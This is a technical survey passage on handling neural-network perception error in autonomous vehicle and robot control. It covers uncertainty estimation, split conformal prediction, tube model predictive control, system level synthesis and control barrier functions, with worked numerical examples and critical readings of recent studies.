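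Averaging the sampled networks' steering angles can be dangerous. If an obstacle blocks the road, half of the networks may steer left and half right, and the average angle would send the car straight into the obstacle. The researchers therefore used the most likely angle. They also computed a decision confidence, the share of sampled networks whose angle lies close to the chosen one.

To measure safety, they simulated many runs and counted those in which the car stayed within set boundaries. A standard inequality gives the number of runs, n, needed to estimate the true probability to within t, except with probability γ:

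n > ln(2/γ)/(2t²).

For t = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, this requires 738 runs. On a roundabout in varied weather, the estimated probability of staying safe was 0.91 for variational inference, 0.77 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.58 for dropout, each within 0.05. Only dropout had a perfect score in the weather used for training, but it failed badly in rain, which lowered its overall score from 0.87 to 0.58. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most exact of the three methods, but its outputs varied widely and took the car across the boundaries more often than those of variational inference.

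In a second test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle in unfamiliar conditions. The controller with variational inference never avoided a collision. The researchers then added warnings. The car slowed if the decision confidence fell below 0.7 or the sampled networks disagreed strongly. If the confidence fell below 0.6, it braked and signalled the driver to take over. This raised the probability of staying safe from 0.00 to 0.90. In familiar conditions, the car stayed safe in every run and never signalled the driver to take over.

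This shows that uncertainty can be a useful warning, but the thresholds came from observing the signal in earlier simulated runs. The statistical guarantee covers the estimated probability of safety in the simulator. It does not limit the error on any image and would not hold on another road.

A later drone experiment shows that control can improve while uncertainty estimates get worse. *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated drone flown through gates by an ensemble of five control networks. Adding dropout to the perception network and passing its varying outputs to the controllers raised the average number of gates cleared from 17.67 to 19.77. It also raised the calibration error, which measures the mismatch between stated and observed confidence, from 0.00129 to 0.00700.

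### Recent comparisons

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test for driving. It studies networks that find road users and other objects in nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, and estimate each object's position in three dimensions. Its main measure for positions is miscalibration, the average gap between the percentage of intervals meant to contain the true position and the percentage that do, taken over all intended percentages. For example, if 90 per cent of intervals are meant to contain the true position but only 80 per cent do, the gap is 10 percentage points. Miscalibration is zero for perfectly calibrated intervals and 50 per cent for intervals that never contain the true position.

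| Source of the position uncertainty | Camera network | Lidar network |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, six runs | 35.9% | 31.6% |
| Ensemble of six networks | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Learned σ output | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| Learned σ, rescaled for each class of object | 1.7% | 1.5% |

Part of this large gap comes from the task. Each run produces its own set of boxes around objects, and a program must decide which boxes show the same object. In crowded scenes it often merged boxes from neighbouring objects. The variance for dropout and ensembles also included only the spread of the merged boxes, not the average of the networks' own variances. A network that estimates one distance has no boxes to merge, so dropout and ensembles might do better there.

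Other tests give no consistent ranking of these methods. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), which estimates depth from single photographs, dropout was overconfident where its errors were large, and ensembles were poor at separating large errors from small ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) found dropout conservative and an ensemble overconfident, although the ensemble's estimates were more accurate. That study used only five test cases, but its advice to check calibration by experiment seems right for all these methods.

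Rescaling σ, as in the last row of the table, is one way to act on such a check. It made the camera network's σ much more accurate on ordinary images, but when Beemelmanns and colleagues artificially corrupted the sensor data, the miscalibration rose from 1.7 to 3.8 per cent. Ordinary rescaling also does not guarantee that the resulting intervals contain the true value often enough.

### Split conformal prediction

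Split conformal prediction provides such a proof under one assumption about the data. It is called "split" because it divides the data into a training set and a calibration set. The procedure for a network that outputs x̂ and σ is as follows.

1. Train the network, then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect n calibration images that played no part in training and for which the true value x is known.
3. Compute the score s = |x − x̂|/σ for each image. A score of 2 means that the error was twice the reported standard deviation.
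4. Choose the permitted failure probability, α. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call it q.
5. For each new image, report the interval from x̂ − qσ to x̂ + qσ.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this score is 2.1. For the ensemble above, with an estimate of 25 metres and σ = 0.8 metres, the error bound is η = 2.1 × 0.8 = 1.68 metres, and the interval is 23.32 to 26.68 metres. If the errors were normally distributed and σ were correct, 90 per cent of them would lie within 1.645σ. A factor of 2.1 therefore suggests that the network's σ is too small or that large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

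The proof needs exchangeability, meaning that the calibration data and the new data could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. Independent samples from the same distribution meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when it is sorted with the 99 calibration scores. With probability 0.9 it is among the 90 lowest, and then it is no larger than q. Ties can only raise the probability that it is no larger than q. The formula has n + 1 instead of n because the new score is ranked along with the n calibration scores.

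This argument holds even if the errors are not normally distributed, the network is inaccurate and σ is a poor estimate of the error. If σ is half as large as it should be on every image, the scores and q both double, and the intervals stay the same. If σ is unrelated to the error, the coverage is still correct, but some intervals are wider than they need to be.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) predicted where vehicles on German motorways would be up to five seconds later, once with dropout and once with an ensemble. They calibrated both methods on 685 traffic scenes, aiming for 95 per cent coverage. Calibration made both reliable on the test data, where dropout reached 95.7 per cent coverage and the ensemble 95.4 per cent. The ensemble, which was the better predictor, gave tighter intervals, with an average width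 of 2.11 compared with 2.61 for dropout.

### What the average hides

The 90 per cent coverage is an average over images. Suppose nine tenths of the images show clear weather and the rest show fog, and the interval contains the true distance in 95 per cent of the clear images but only 45 per cent of the foggy ones. The overall coverage is then 90 per cent, although the interval misses the true distance in most foggy images. The guarantee also does not limit how far outside the interval the true distance can lie.

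The average also runs over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set of 99 images may contain few large errors and give a q that is too small. If the images are independent, the true coverage varies between sets of this size with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 9,999 images, the standard deviation is 0.3 points.

A better score can make the intervals follow the difficulty of each case more closely. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, train a small second network for this purpose. For robot navigation, the network receives 20 features of each point on a planned path, such as passage width and obstacle density, and outputs a safety margin. Training penalises a margin that is too small four times as heavily as one that is too large. A calibration step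 on separate data then shifts all the margins by the same amount.

The researchers tested the method in five simulated environments with hidden obstacles, errors in the robot's estimated position and lidar that missed some glass. Without margins, the robot reached its goal in about 78 per cent of trials. Using the same conformal margin everywhere raised this to 87.8 per cent but made paths 12.2 per cent longer. The learned margins raised it to 91.5 per cent and made paths only 4.5 per cent longer, because they were wide where the robot needed clearance and narrow elsewhere. A conformal guarantee of 90 per cent coverage does not imply these success rates, which are for whole trips.

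For object detection, the second network sets the width of an interval around each edge of a box in the image. The intervals were 46 to 54 per cent narrower than those of standard conformal prediction, and the extra computation took about 3.5 milliseconds per image on a small computer. Part of the narrowing came from lower coverage. On the driving dataset BDD100K, the average width fell from 59.8 to 28.8 pixels and coverage fell from 91.9 to 89.6 per cent. On Cityscapes, another driving dataset, coverage fell from 91.2 to 88.7 per cent.

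The averages combine 94.2 per cent coverage for small objects with 84.7 per cent for large ones. Kumar and colleagues set a lower target for large objects because their intervals are widest in pixels. In a driving scene, the objects that look largest are often the nearest, so a car designer might well set a higher target for large objects than for small ones.

Kumar and colleagues weaken the formal guarantee by smoothing the threshold, because the standard proof does not cover a smoothed threshold. They average five neighbouring scores, three of which lie below the score that the proof requires. On five image-classification datasets, coverage was between 88.0 and 89.9 per cent, slightly under the target of 90, though the shortfall may have other causes.

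### Calibration data from a closed loop

Images from a moving car are rarely exchangeable. A five-minute drive at ten images per second yields 3,000 images, but if the sun is low throughout, its glare affects nearly all of them. The errors are correlated, so the 3,000 images contain much less information than 3,000 from separate drives. A safer approach is to treat each drive as one calibration point and collect many drives.

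The controller can also affect the network's errors, because it changes the images the camera records. Suppose engineers calibrate a network while the car follows at 15 metres and find errors of up to two metres. If they then add a safety margin that makes the car follow at 20 metres, the vehicle ahead looks smaller, and the errors may be larger than any in the calibration data.

Other road users add to the problem because they react to the controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a circular dependence in which changing the controller changes how nearby pedestrians behave, and new calibration data on their behaviour change the controller again. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes the same difficulty for a controller that is first run without a margin. Engineers use the data from those runs to set the margin, but other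 agents react differently once the controller uses it, so the data no longer match their behaviour.

One response is to recalibrate after every change of controller and allow for the difference between the old and new controllers. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset to the old threshold to account for this difference. CBFs and CLFs are functions used to prove safety and stability. The offset is valid only if the engineers know a limit on how much changing the controller can change the scores. Weather and new surroundings can also break exchangeability, and detecting this requires monitoring while the car is in use.

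### Coverage over many steps

A controller needs the error bound to hold at every step, so 90 per cent coverage per step is far too low. If failures were independent, the chance of completing 20 steps without one would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. In practice failures are correlated, which usually raises this chance, but nobody knows by how much.

The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, however the failures are correlated (the union bound). For a total of 0.1 over 20 steps, it is enough to allow α = 0.1/20 = 0.005 at each step. The required position, ⌈0.995(n + 1)⌉, must not exceed n, which requires at least 199 calibration drives. With exactly 199, the threshold for each step is the largest of the 199 scores, so a single bad drive determines it.

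Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most α requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration points. Twenty steps of 0.1 seconds cover only two seconds of driving. An hour has 36,000 steps, for which the union bound would require at least 359,999 hour-long drives. Meeting the 10⁻⁹ threshold required of aircraft would take about a billion points even for a single step.

Calibrating on the worst moment of each drive is far more economical. The score of a drive is then

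s = max over k of |e[k]|/σ[k].

Each drive gives one number, so the ordinary procedure applies, and 99 drives are more than enough for a joint coverage of 90 per cent. However, the same threshold applies to every step, so the bound is wide at the easy steps, where perception is good. Other methods weight each step so that steps with small errors get tighter bounds.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

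Time often predicts the size of the error poorly. If a car enters a bend a second later than usual, the large errors that occur in the bend also come a second later. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) therefore makes the error bound depend on the state. It divides the states into regions S₁ to S_M and computes a separate bound ηᵢ for each.

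The score of a run in region Sᵢ is the largest error during the time it spends there. Conformal prediction with failure probability αᵢ turns these scores into ηᵢ. If the αᵢ add up to α, the union bound gives

P(|e[k]| ≤ η(x[k]) at every step k) ≥ 1 − α,

where η(x) is the bound for the region that contains x. The sum now runs over regions instead of steps. For α = 0.05 and equal shares, seven regions need at least 139 calibration runs, whereas a separate bound for each of 90 steps would need 1,799.

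A genetic algorithm chooses the borders of the regions by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates found so far. It searches for borders that give small error bounds, with most weight on regions that the system visits often and on early steps, whose errors have the most time to spread. It can also give each region its own αᵢ, so a region with large errors may get a larger share of the permitted failures, which tightens its bound. The search uses separate runs from those that set the bounds, because otherwise the regions would be fitted to the calibration data and the proof would fail.

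The last stage calculates reachable sets with a method like the one described earlier, using η(x) as the worst-case bound. These sets contain the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on two systems with α = 0.05. The first is Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must gain momentum on one hill to climb another. In their version, a network estimates the car's position from blurred images. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to take a corner. They collected 4,000 runs for each system and kept half for testing. The table compares their tightest results with those of a method that weights the bounds by time step.

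| | Bounds by region | Bounds by time |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width of the reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Mountain Car: test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: total area of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: smallest proved distance to a wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: test runs within the error bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
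| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

On Mountain Car, the reachable sets were 21 per cent smaller, but the calculation took five times as long. When a reachable set overlaps two regions, the program must follow both cases, so the number of cases grows with every border. Using fewer regions reduces the number of borders but loosens the bounds, and with only two regions the sets were much larger than those of the time-based method. On the racing car, the difference in total area was only half a per cent. The extra centimetre of proved distance to the wall is more useful, because the car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, and most of the large perception errors occur near the corner.

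To limit the number of cases, the program groups similar reachable sets and encloses each group in one larger set. For the racing car, allowing at most 25 cases per step cut the computation time from 213 to 49 hours, but the proved distance to the wall fell to 9 centimetres. Allowing 50 cases took 74 hours and brought the distance back to almost 20 centimetres. These times are acceptable at the design stage but far too long for the computation to run in a moving car.

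The coverage figures agree with the theory. With 2,000 test runs and a true coverage of 95 per cent, chance alone shifts the measured coverage by about half a percentage point, so 94.2 per cent is only slightly low. The network had learned from sharp images, so Geng and colleagues present the blurred ones as a test under distribution shift. However, the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the shift was between training and calibration, which conformal prediction allows. The guarantee would not hold if the blur became worse after calibration.

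The calibration runs used the same controller as the test runs. This satisfies exchangeability, but the bounds are guaranteed only for that controller. If engineers use the bounds to design a more cautious controller, they must collect new runs and calibrate again.

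## Planning with safety margins for perception error

Given an error bound, the controller has to choose inputs that are safe for every state within that distance of the estimate. One common method is model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short plan and carries out only its first step. For example, a car might plan its acceleration for the next three seconds and replan from the latest images every tenth of a second.

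Tube model predictive control adds a margin to each plan by surrounding every point of a central trajectory with a set. These sets together form the tube, and the optimiser accepts a plan only if the whole tube satisfies the constraints. Checking every point of the tube would take too long, so the program usually shrinks the safe set by the width of the tube and keeps the central trajectory inside what remains.

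### Tubes with feedback

The earlier lane-keeping example had an error bound of 0.5 metres and disturbances of up to 0.05 metres. Suppose a planner chooses a central path for that car, and the controller removes 60 per cent of the estimated deviation from the path at every step. The deviation follows the same recursion as before, so it never exceeds 0.58 metres. If the lane leaves one metre on each side, the central path must stay within 0.42 metres of the middle. The corrections can reach 0.65 metres per step, so the plan must also leave that much of the steering range unused.

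The corrections keep the tube from growing. If the car followed its planned steering without them, the disturbances would add up and the half-width would rise from 0.5 metres to 1 metre in ten steps.

Niknejad and colleagues built a controller of this kind for a small wheeled robot with a camera. Their tube has two parts, the estimation error and the distance between the state estimate and the plan. They chose two gains so that each part stays within its set. One gain determines how strongly each new measurement changes the estimate, and the other determines how strongly the robot steers back towards the plan. The sets need not be centred on zero, so they can describe a network whose errors are biased in one direction. In simulations and on the robot, this controller bounded the error and controlled the robot better than designs that assume normally distributed noise. The guarantee depends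 on an assumed bound on the perception error, which has to hold throughout the region where the robot operates.

### A cruise controller with a conformal tube

Conformal prediction can supply the width of the tube. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2025), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, did this for a car that uses two front cameras to follow another vehicle. The state consists of the gap, the relative speed (the lead vehicle's speed minus the car's) and the car's own speed, which the car measures directly.

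An ensemble of three networks of different designs estimates the gap and its standard deviation σ. Split conformal prediction then calibrates a factor q, so that the interval around the estimate has a half-width of qσ. The relative speed is calculated from the change between two successive gap estimates, corrected for the car's own acceleration. Its interval has a half-width of q(σ[k] + σ[k−1])/h, where h is the time between the two estimates. The gap half-widths are added because the two estimates may be wrong in opposite directions.

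The centre of the tube follows the equations of motion. Its half-widths, before multiplication by q, follow

r[k+1] = |A| r[k],

where |A| is the matrix A with every entry replaced by its absolute value. In this model, the half-width of the relative speed stays constant, and the half-width of the gap grows by h times that amount at every step.

With σ = 0.8 metres for both images and q = 2.1, as in the earlier example, and with h = 1 second, the current gap is uncertain by 1.68 metres and the relative speed by 3.36 metres per second. The half-width of the gap's interval is therefore 5.04 metres after one second, 8.40 after two and 11.76 after three. If the car must keep at least 10 metres of distance, the central trajectory must have a gap of at least 21.76 metres after three seconds. Estimating the relative speed from images only 0.1 seconds apart would raise its uncertainty to 33.6 metres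 per second, and hardly any plan would pass.

This tube grows quickly because it doesn't account for feedback. It shows where the car could be if it carried out the plan without taking more images. The car makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, so it never follows one to the end, but the tube for each plan still has to be wide enough for that case.

The planner computes the accelerations by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic objective under linear constraints. The objective penalises strong acceleration, sudden changes in acceleration, relative speed and deviation from the driver's set speed. The constraints keep the whole tube at least 10 metres from the car ahead, the speed between 0 and 20 metres per second, and the acceleration between −6 and 6 metres per second squared. Each plan covers three one-second steps.

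If the intervals are wide or the gap is short, there may be no plan that satisfies these constraints. Li and colleagues therefore designed a second version in which the optimiser also chooses the threshold, q̂, with an objective that favours larger values. A solution then always exists. If n̂ of the n calibration scores are no larger than q̂, the program reports a failure rate of α̂ = 1 − n̂/(n + 1) per image. If q̂ is negative, even the central trajectory breaks the distance constraint, and the car brakes as hard as it can.

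The researchers trained the networks on 29,580 samples from the driving simulator CARLA and calibrated them on another 10,000. The training images all show the same model of car on one map, at noon in clear weather. On a desktop computer with a powerful graphics processor, perception took about 14 milliseconds and solving the quadratic program took 0.06 milliseconds, so the optimisation adds almost no delay.

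In a test drive under the training conditions, the 80 per cent intervals followed the true gap well. They widened beyond 20 metres, where the car ahead is little more than a dark dot in the image. They also widened in heavy rain, at night, and when the researchers changed every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's loss. In the closed-loop test, the following car started too close, braked hard and reached a safe distance after two seconds. The car ahead then slowed, and the following car matched its speed.

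### How much the cruise controller guarantees

The tube is correct only if the gap intervals for both images are correct. If each interval fails with probability α, the union bound guarantees that the tube is correct with probability at least 1 − 2α. Intervals with 80 per cent coverage therefore guarantee only 60 per cent for the plan. Guaranteeing 99 per cent would take 99.5 per cent coverage per image. The 10,000 calibration samples are enough for this, but q would be larger and the car would have to keep a longer distance. Even then, the guarantee covers only a single three-second plan, and the car makes ten plans a second.

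The proof also assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. If that car is driving at 20 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap after three seconds is 27 metres shorter than planned, more than twice the half-width in the example. The following car detects the shrinking gap and replans, which is why it coped when the car ahead slowed down in the test. But the stated probability does not cover braking by the car ahead, which is the main danger for a cruise controller. A standard remedy is to add the possible braking to the tube as a disturbance, which requires longer following distances.

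The conformal theorem requires a confidence level fixed in advance. The version that always finds a plan also violates this requirement, because it chooses the level after the image arrives. Suppose 90 per cent of calibration images show long gaps, with scores below 1, and the rest show short gaps, with scores of about 2. A short gap leaves little room, so the optimiser might choose q̂ = 1.5. Since 90 per cent of the calibration scores are lower, it would report a failure rate of about 10 per cent per image and guarantee 80 per cent safety. But short-gap images have scores of about 2, so the interval would miss the true gap in every one of them.

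*Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) confirms that standard conformal prediction gives no guarantee for a level chosen from the data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, obtain one by using E, the ratio of the new score to the average of all n + 1 scores, including the new one. Under exchangeability, the expected value of E is 1. The prediction set for level α contains every candidate value for which E is below 1/α, so it misses the true value only when E is at least 1/α there. If a miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0, this number divided by α never exceeds E, so the average of the quotient is at most 1, however the system chose α. According to *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025), this means roughly that the overall miss rate is no higher than the average of the chosen levels.

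The drawback is wider intervals. If the errors are normally distributed and σ is correct, the average score is 0.8, so the interval at α = 0.1 extends about 8σ to either side, compared with 1.645σ for the ordinary conformal interval. A cruise controller using these wider intervals would have to stay very far behind the car ahead.

The wider intervals in rain and at night suggest that σ responds to unfamiliar images, but they do not restore exchangeability, because the threshold q still comes from clear days. If σ doubles at night while the errors triple, the scores rise by half, and an interval that used to cover 90 per cent of the errors will cover fewer. Measuring how many it covers requires calibration data collected at night.

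### Designing the response to perception error

The tube controllers above assume a fixed error bound. For a real network, the bound depends on where the system goes, since errors tend to be larger far from the training data, and perception errors can themselves push the system away from that data. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) showed in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* how to resolve this circular dependence for linear systems using system level synthesis.

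System level synthesis designs the closed-loop response directly. For any linear controller, the state is a weighted sum of past disturbances w and past perception errors e:

x[k] = Σₜ (Φ_w(t) w[k−t] + Φ_e(t) e[k−t]).

Φ_e(t) is the effect of an error on the state t steps later. In the lane-keeping example with a gain of 0.6, an error of one metre moves the car 0.6 metres in the opposite direction at the next step. Of that shift, 0.24 metres remain one step later and 0.096 metres the step after that. The absolute values of these effects add up to 1, so errors of up to η can push the car at most η off course. With a gain of 1.5, the sum is 3 and the car can be pushed up to 3η off course.

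Searching for the controller directly is hard because the state depends on the controller's gains in a complicated way. But the state depends linearly on the responses Φ_w and Φ_e, and linear equations describe exactly which responses some controller can produce. Standard optimisation methods can therefore find the best responses, and a formula then recovers the controller. In the lane-keeping example, even the best controller cannot bring the sum below 1, for the same reason that the half-width could not fall below η.

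Dean and colleagues describe perception as

p(z) = Cx + e,

where z is the image, p is the perception network and C picks out the part of the state that the network estimates, such as position. They assume that the error grows at a limited rate away from the training data. If x_d is a training state and x is within a distance r of it, then

‖e‖ ≤ R₀ + S‖x − x_d‖,

where R₀ is the largest error on the training data and S is a slope. Let φ be the total effect of perception errors, which is 1 or 3 in the examples above, and let D be the largest distance from the training data that the system would reach with perfect perception. The system then stays within D + φ‖e‖ of the data, where ‖e‖ now stands for the largest error during the run. Putting this into the first inequality and solving for ‖e‖ gives

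‖e‖ ≤ (R₀ + SD)/(1 − Sφ).

This holds if Sφ is below 1 and the system stays within the distance r for which the slope is valid. Suppose R₀ = 0.2 metres, S = 0.3 and D = 0.3 metres. With φ = 1, the error is at most 0.41 metres and the car stays within 0.71 metres of the training data. With φ = 3, the error bound rises to 2.9 metres and the distance bound to 9 metres, which is far outside any region where a slope measured near the data would be reliable.

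The formula also shows why the training data must be dense near the planned trajectory. If the data are sparse and D is 1 metre, the error bound for φ = 1 rises from 0.41 to 0.71 metres, and the car may end up 1.7 metres from the nearest training state. Measuring S takes even more data. Dean and colleagues sample extra points around each training state, take the steepest slope they find and add a margin for the gaps between samples. Ten points in each direction means 100 points around every training state for a system with two state variables and 10,000 for one with four, regardless of the number of pixels.

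The researchers prove that, for some systems, the condition that Sφ stays below 1 cannot be relaxed. In the lane-keeping example with S = 1, the error could be e = −x, so the network would always report that the car is in the middle of the lane and the controller would never correct anything.

They tested the method on simple simulated vehicles, one of them with 800 × 600 pixel dashboard images from CARLA, and compared it with two standard designs that treat perception error as ordinary noise. Over 200 runs, the new controllers kept the vehicle close to the training data, while the standard controllers drove it away from the data to where perception failed. The convolutional network in these tests needed about 30,000 training images for a single fixed route, which suggests how much data dense coverage of real roads would require.

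### Planning where perception is good

*VISION-SLS*, published in April 2026, extends system level synthesis to nonlinear systems and to error bounds that vary from place to place. The method plans the trajectory and the responses together, so the optimiser can choose a route where the images are more informative.

Images contain far too many numbers for such a planner, so the method first passes each image through DINOv2, a pretrained, general-purpose image network. A small network then reduces the result to a few numbers that should equal a linear function of the state. Its training also favors numbers from which the full state can be worked out over several steps. For the simulated car, the network outputs three numbers, which depend on position and heading.

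Next, the researchers measure the remaining error at many states and fit a polynomial, b(x), that should lie above it. The fit keeps the polynomial low on average but penalises errors that exceed it. In a simulated car park, they checked the polynomial at 500 random states. It covered 91.4 per cent of the errors with 50 calibration points, 97.4 per cent with 250 and 99 per cent with 500. Using 1,500 points brought no further gain. The method does not guarantee these rates for other states, and the researchers mention conformal prediction as a possible replacement.

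The planner then computes a margin for every step of the plan. For a single state variable, it is

margin[k] = Σₜ (|Φ_w(t)| w_max + |Φ_e(t)| b(x[k−t])),

where w_max is the largest disturbance and x is the planned state. In the lane-keeping example, a constant b of 0.5 metres gives the familiar margin of 0.58 metres. If the car's last two images come from a place where b is only 0.1 metres, the margin falls to 0.25 metres. A short detour through such a place can therefore let the car pass through a narrow gap afterwards.

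In the car park, the researchers hid the middle of the scene from an overhead camera. The method's route avoided the hidden area, whereas a planner that assumed perfect perception drove through it and ended with much wider tubes. The table compares the method with that planner and with one that plans for good images but has no safety margins. Each percentage is the share of 750 simulated runs that broke a constraint.

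| System | *VISION-SLS* | Planner assuming perfect perception | Planner without margins | Planning time of *VISION-SLS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving in a plane | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% | 1.2 s |
| Car, overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% | 3.6 s |
| Quadrotor drone, onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% | 5.6 s |
| Humanoid robot, no camera | 0% | 0% | 98% | 3.2 hours |

The 1.6 per cent for the car is 12 runs, and under a valid worst-case guarantee there would have been none. At least two assumptions may have failed. The error bound covered only 99 per cent of the tested states, and the implementation left out the error from approximating the nonlinear motion with a linear model. The researchers justify leaving it out by saying that the tubes contained the trajectories in every case, which is hard to reconcile with the result for the car.

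The method also worked on a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in an office. This test used the small network, trained on 1,096 images, and a constant error bound that covered 99.8 per cent of the errors along the route. The robot reached its goal without a collision in all three runs and stayed within the computed tubes. With only three runs, the failure rate could be as high as 63 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

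Planning for the TurtleBot took 5.8 seconds, but the robot received a new command every 0.2 seconds, so the method computes the route and the feedback gains before the robot moves. During the run, the robot only multiplies matrices. This is sufficient among office furniture, but traffic would require new plans within a fraction of a second. Planning a 0.6-second backflip for the humanoid took 3.2 hours. The humanoid test used joint angles and body position instead of images, so it did not test perception.

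### Sets around a moving person

In the examples so far, perception error makes the machine's own position or its distance from another object uncertain. When a person is near an industrial robot, the future position of the person's body is uncertain. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) predict sets of future body positions from camera images and plan the robot's motion around them.

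The robot uses an existing safety program, SARA shield. In every cycle, the program takes the next short piece of the intended motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a complete stop. It then computes all the space the robot could occupy until the stop, and all the space the person could occupy in that time. If the two spaces do not overlap, the robot carries out the next piece. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed this check, including its braking manoeuvre. As long as the predicted spaces are correct, the robot always has a safe way to stop.

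Earlier versions of the program assumed that each part of the body could move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, the speed given in the safety standard ISO 13855. Thumm and colleagues instead train a network to predict the positions of 13 joints over the next ten images, or 0.4 seconds, and the uncertainty of each predicted position. Split conformal prediction turns each uncertainty into a sphere around the joint, using the largest standard deviation in any direction as σ. The spheres grow at 2 metres per second between and beyond the predicted times, and the program joins neighbouring spheres to cover whole limbs.

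They aimed for 99.99 per cent coverage and compared two ways of calibrating. One uses a separate threshold for each joint and time. The other uses a single threshold based on the largest score over all joints and times, like the earlier method that calibrates on the worst moment of each drive. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) uses the same approach for the planned motion of vehicles, including some with trailers, where a small error in orientation can greatly enlarge the space the trailer might occupy.

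| | ISO 13855 speed limit | Separate thresholds | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median volume of the sets | 0.686 m³ | 0.090 m³ | 0.413 m³ |
| Volume exceeded by 5% of the sets | 3.24 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 6.35 m³ |
| Predictions with a joint outside its set | 0.29% | 1.3% | 0.046% |
| Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

Thumm and colleagues emphasise the separate thresholds, whose sets are typically 7.6 times smaller than those based on the speed limit. Yet the single threshold seems the better choice where safety matters most, because it fails less often than the speed limit and its typical set is still smaller. However, its largest sets are huge, so the robot would sometimes stop unnecessarily.

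The bottom row of the table relates coverage to harm, since a wrong prediction is dangerous only if the robot then touches the person. The researchers placed the 436 failed predictions from the test with separate thresholds at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times. Four placements led to contact in a motion that the program had judged safe. Multiplying the rate of failed predictions, the rate of contact after a failure and the 900,000 safety checks per hour gives about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Allowing for statistical uncertainty at 99.999 per cent confidence raises this to 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, just under the limit of 10⁻⁶ for the safety level that such robots usually need.

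That figure depends heavily on how people move around the robot. In the simulation, the person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If the failure rate grew in proportion to this time, somebody who worked in the robot's path all the time would face a rate about 26 times higher, far above the limit. The calibration motions also come from only one person and the test motions from another, so the two sets are not clearly exchangeable. With separate thresholds, 0.016 per cent of the joint positions fell outside their spheres instead of the intended 0.01 per cent.

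When an image looks unfamiliar, the program replaces the estimated pose with one from an earlier prediction. This avoids many unnecessary stops, but the calibration did not include reused predictions. In every test on a real robot arm, the arm stopped before the person could reach it. Certification would still require more than a low failure rate. Among other things, it would require protection against hardware faults, and the system has only one processing channel with no backup.

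## Control barrier functions that allow for perception error

The planners in the previous section check a whole plan before the system carries out its first step. A control barrier function allows a simpler check, a condition on only the current control input. A system that meets this condition at every moment never leaves the safe set. Engineers can add the check to almost any controller as a safety filter, a program that lets safe inputs through and changes unsafe ones as little as possible.

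### Slowing down near the boundary

A barrier function, h, is a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. (In this section, h does not mean the sampling period.) If a car must stay at least 5 metres behind the car ahead and d is the gap, then h = d − 5 is a barrier function. The filter allows h to fall, but only at a rate proportional to its current value:

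dh/dt ≥ −κh.

On the boundary, h is zero and cannot fall any further. The rate constant κ determines how early the system has to slow down.

Let u be the speed at which the car closes the gap, and let κ be 1 per second. Since dh/dt = −u, the condition becomes u ≤ d − 5. The car may close at up to 4 metres per second when the gap is 9 metres, but at no more than 1 metre per second when it is 6 metres. Even if the car always closes at the limit, the distance left to the boundary shrinks by 63 per cent every second and never reaches zero.

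For most vehicles, the rate of change of h is the sum of a part that does not depend on the input and a part proportional to it. The condition is then

a(x) + b(x)u + κh(x) ≥ 0,

where a(x) is the rate at which h would change with no input, and b(x) is the effect of one unit of input on that rate. In the example, a = 0 and b = −1. The function h is a control barrier function if every state in the safe set has at least one input that meets the condition. The filter finds the input closest to the planned one:

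minimise (u − u_plan)² subject to a(x) + b(x)u + κh(x) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program, like the one in the cruise controller, but it chooses only the current input. At a gap of 9 metres, the filter leaves a planned closing speed of 2 metres per second unchanged and reduces a planned closing speed of 6 metres per second to 4.

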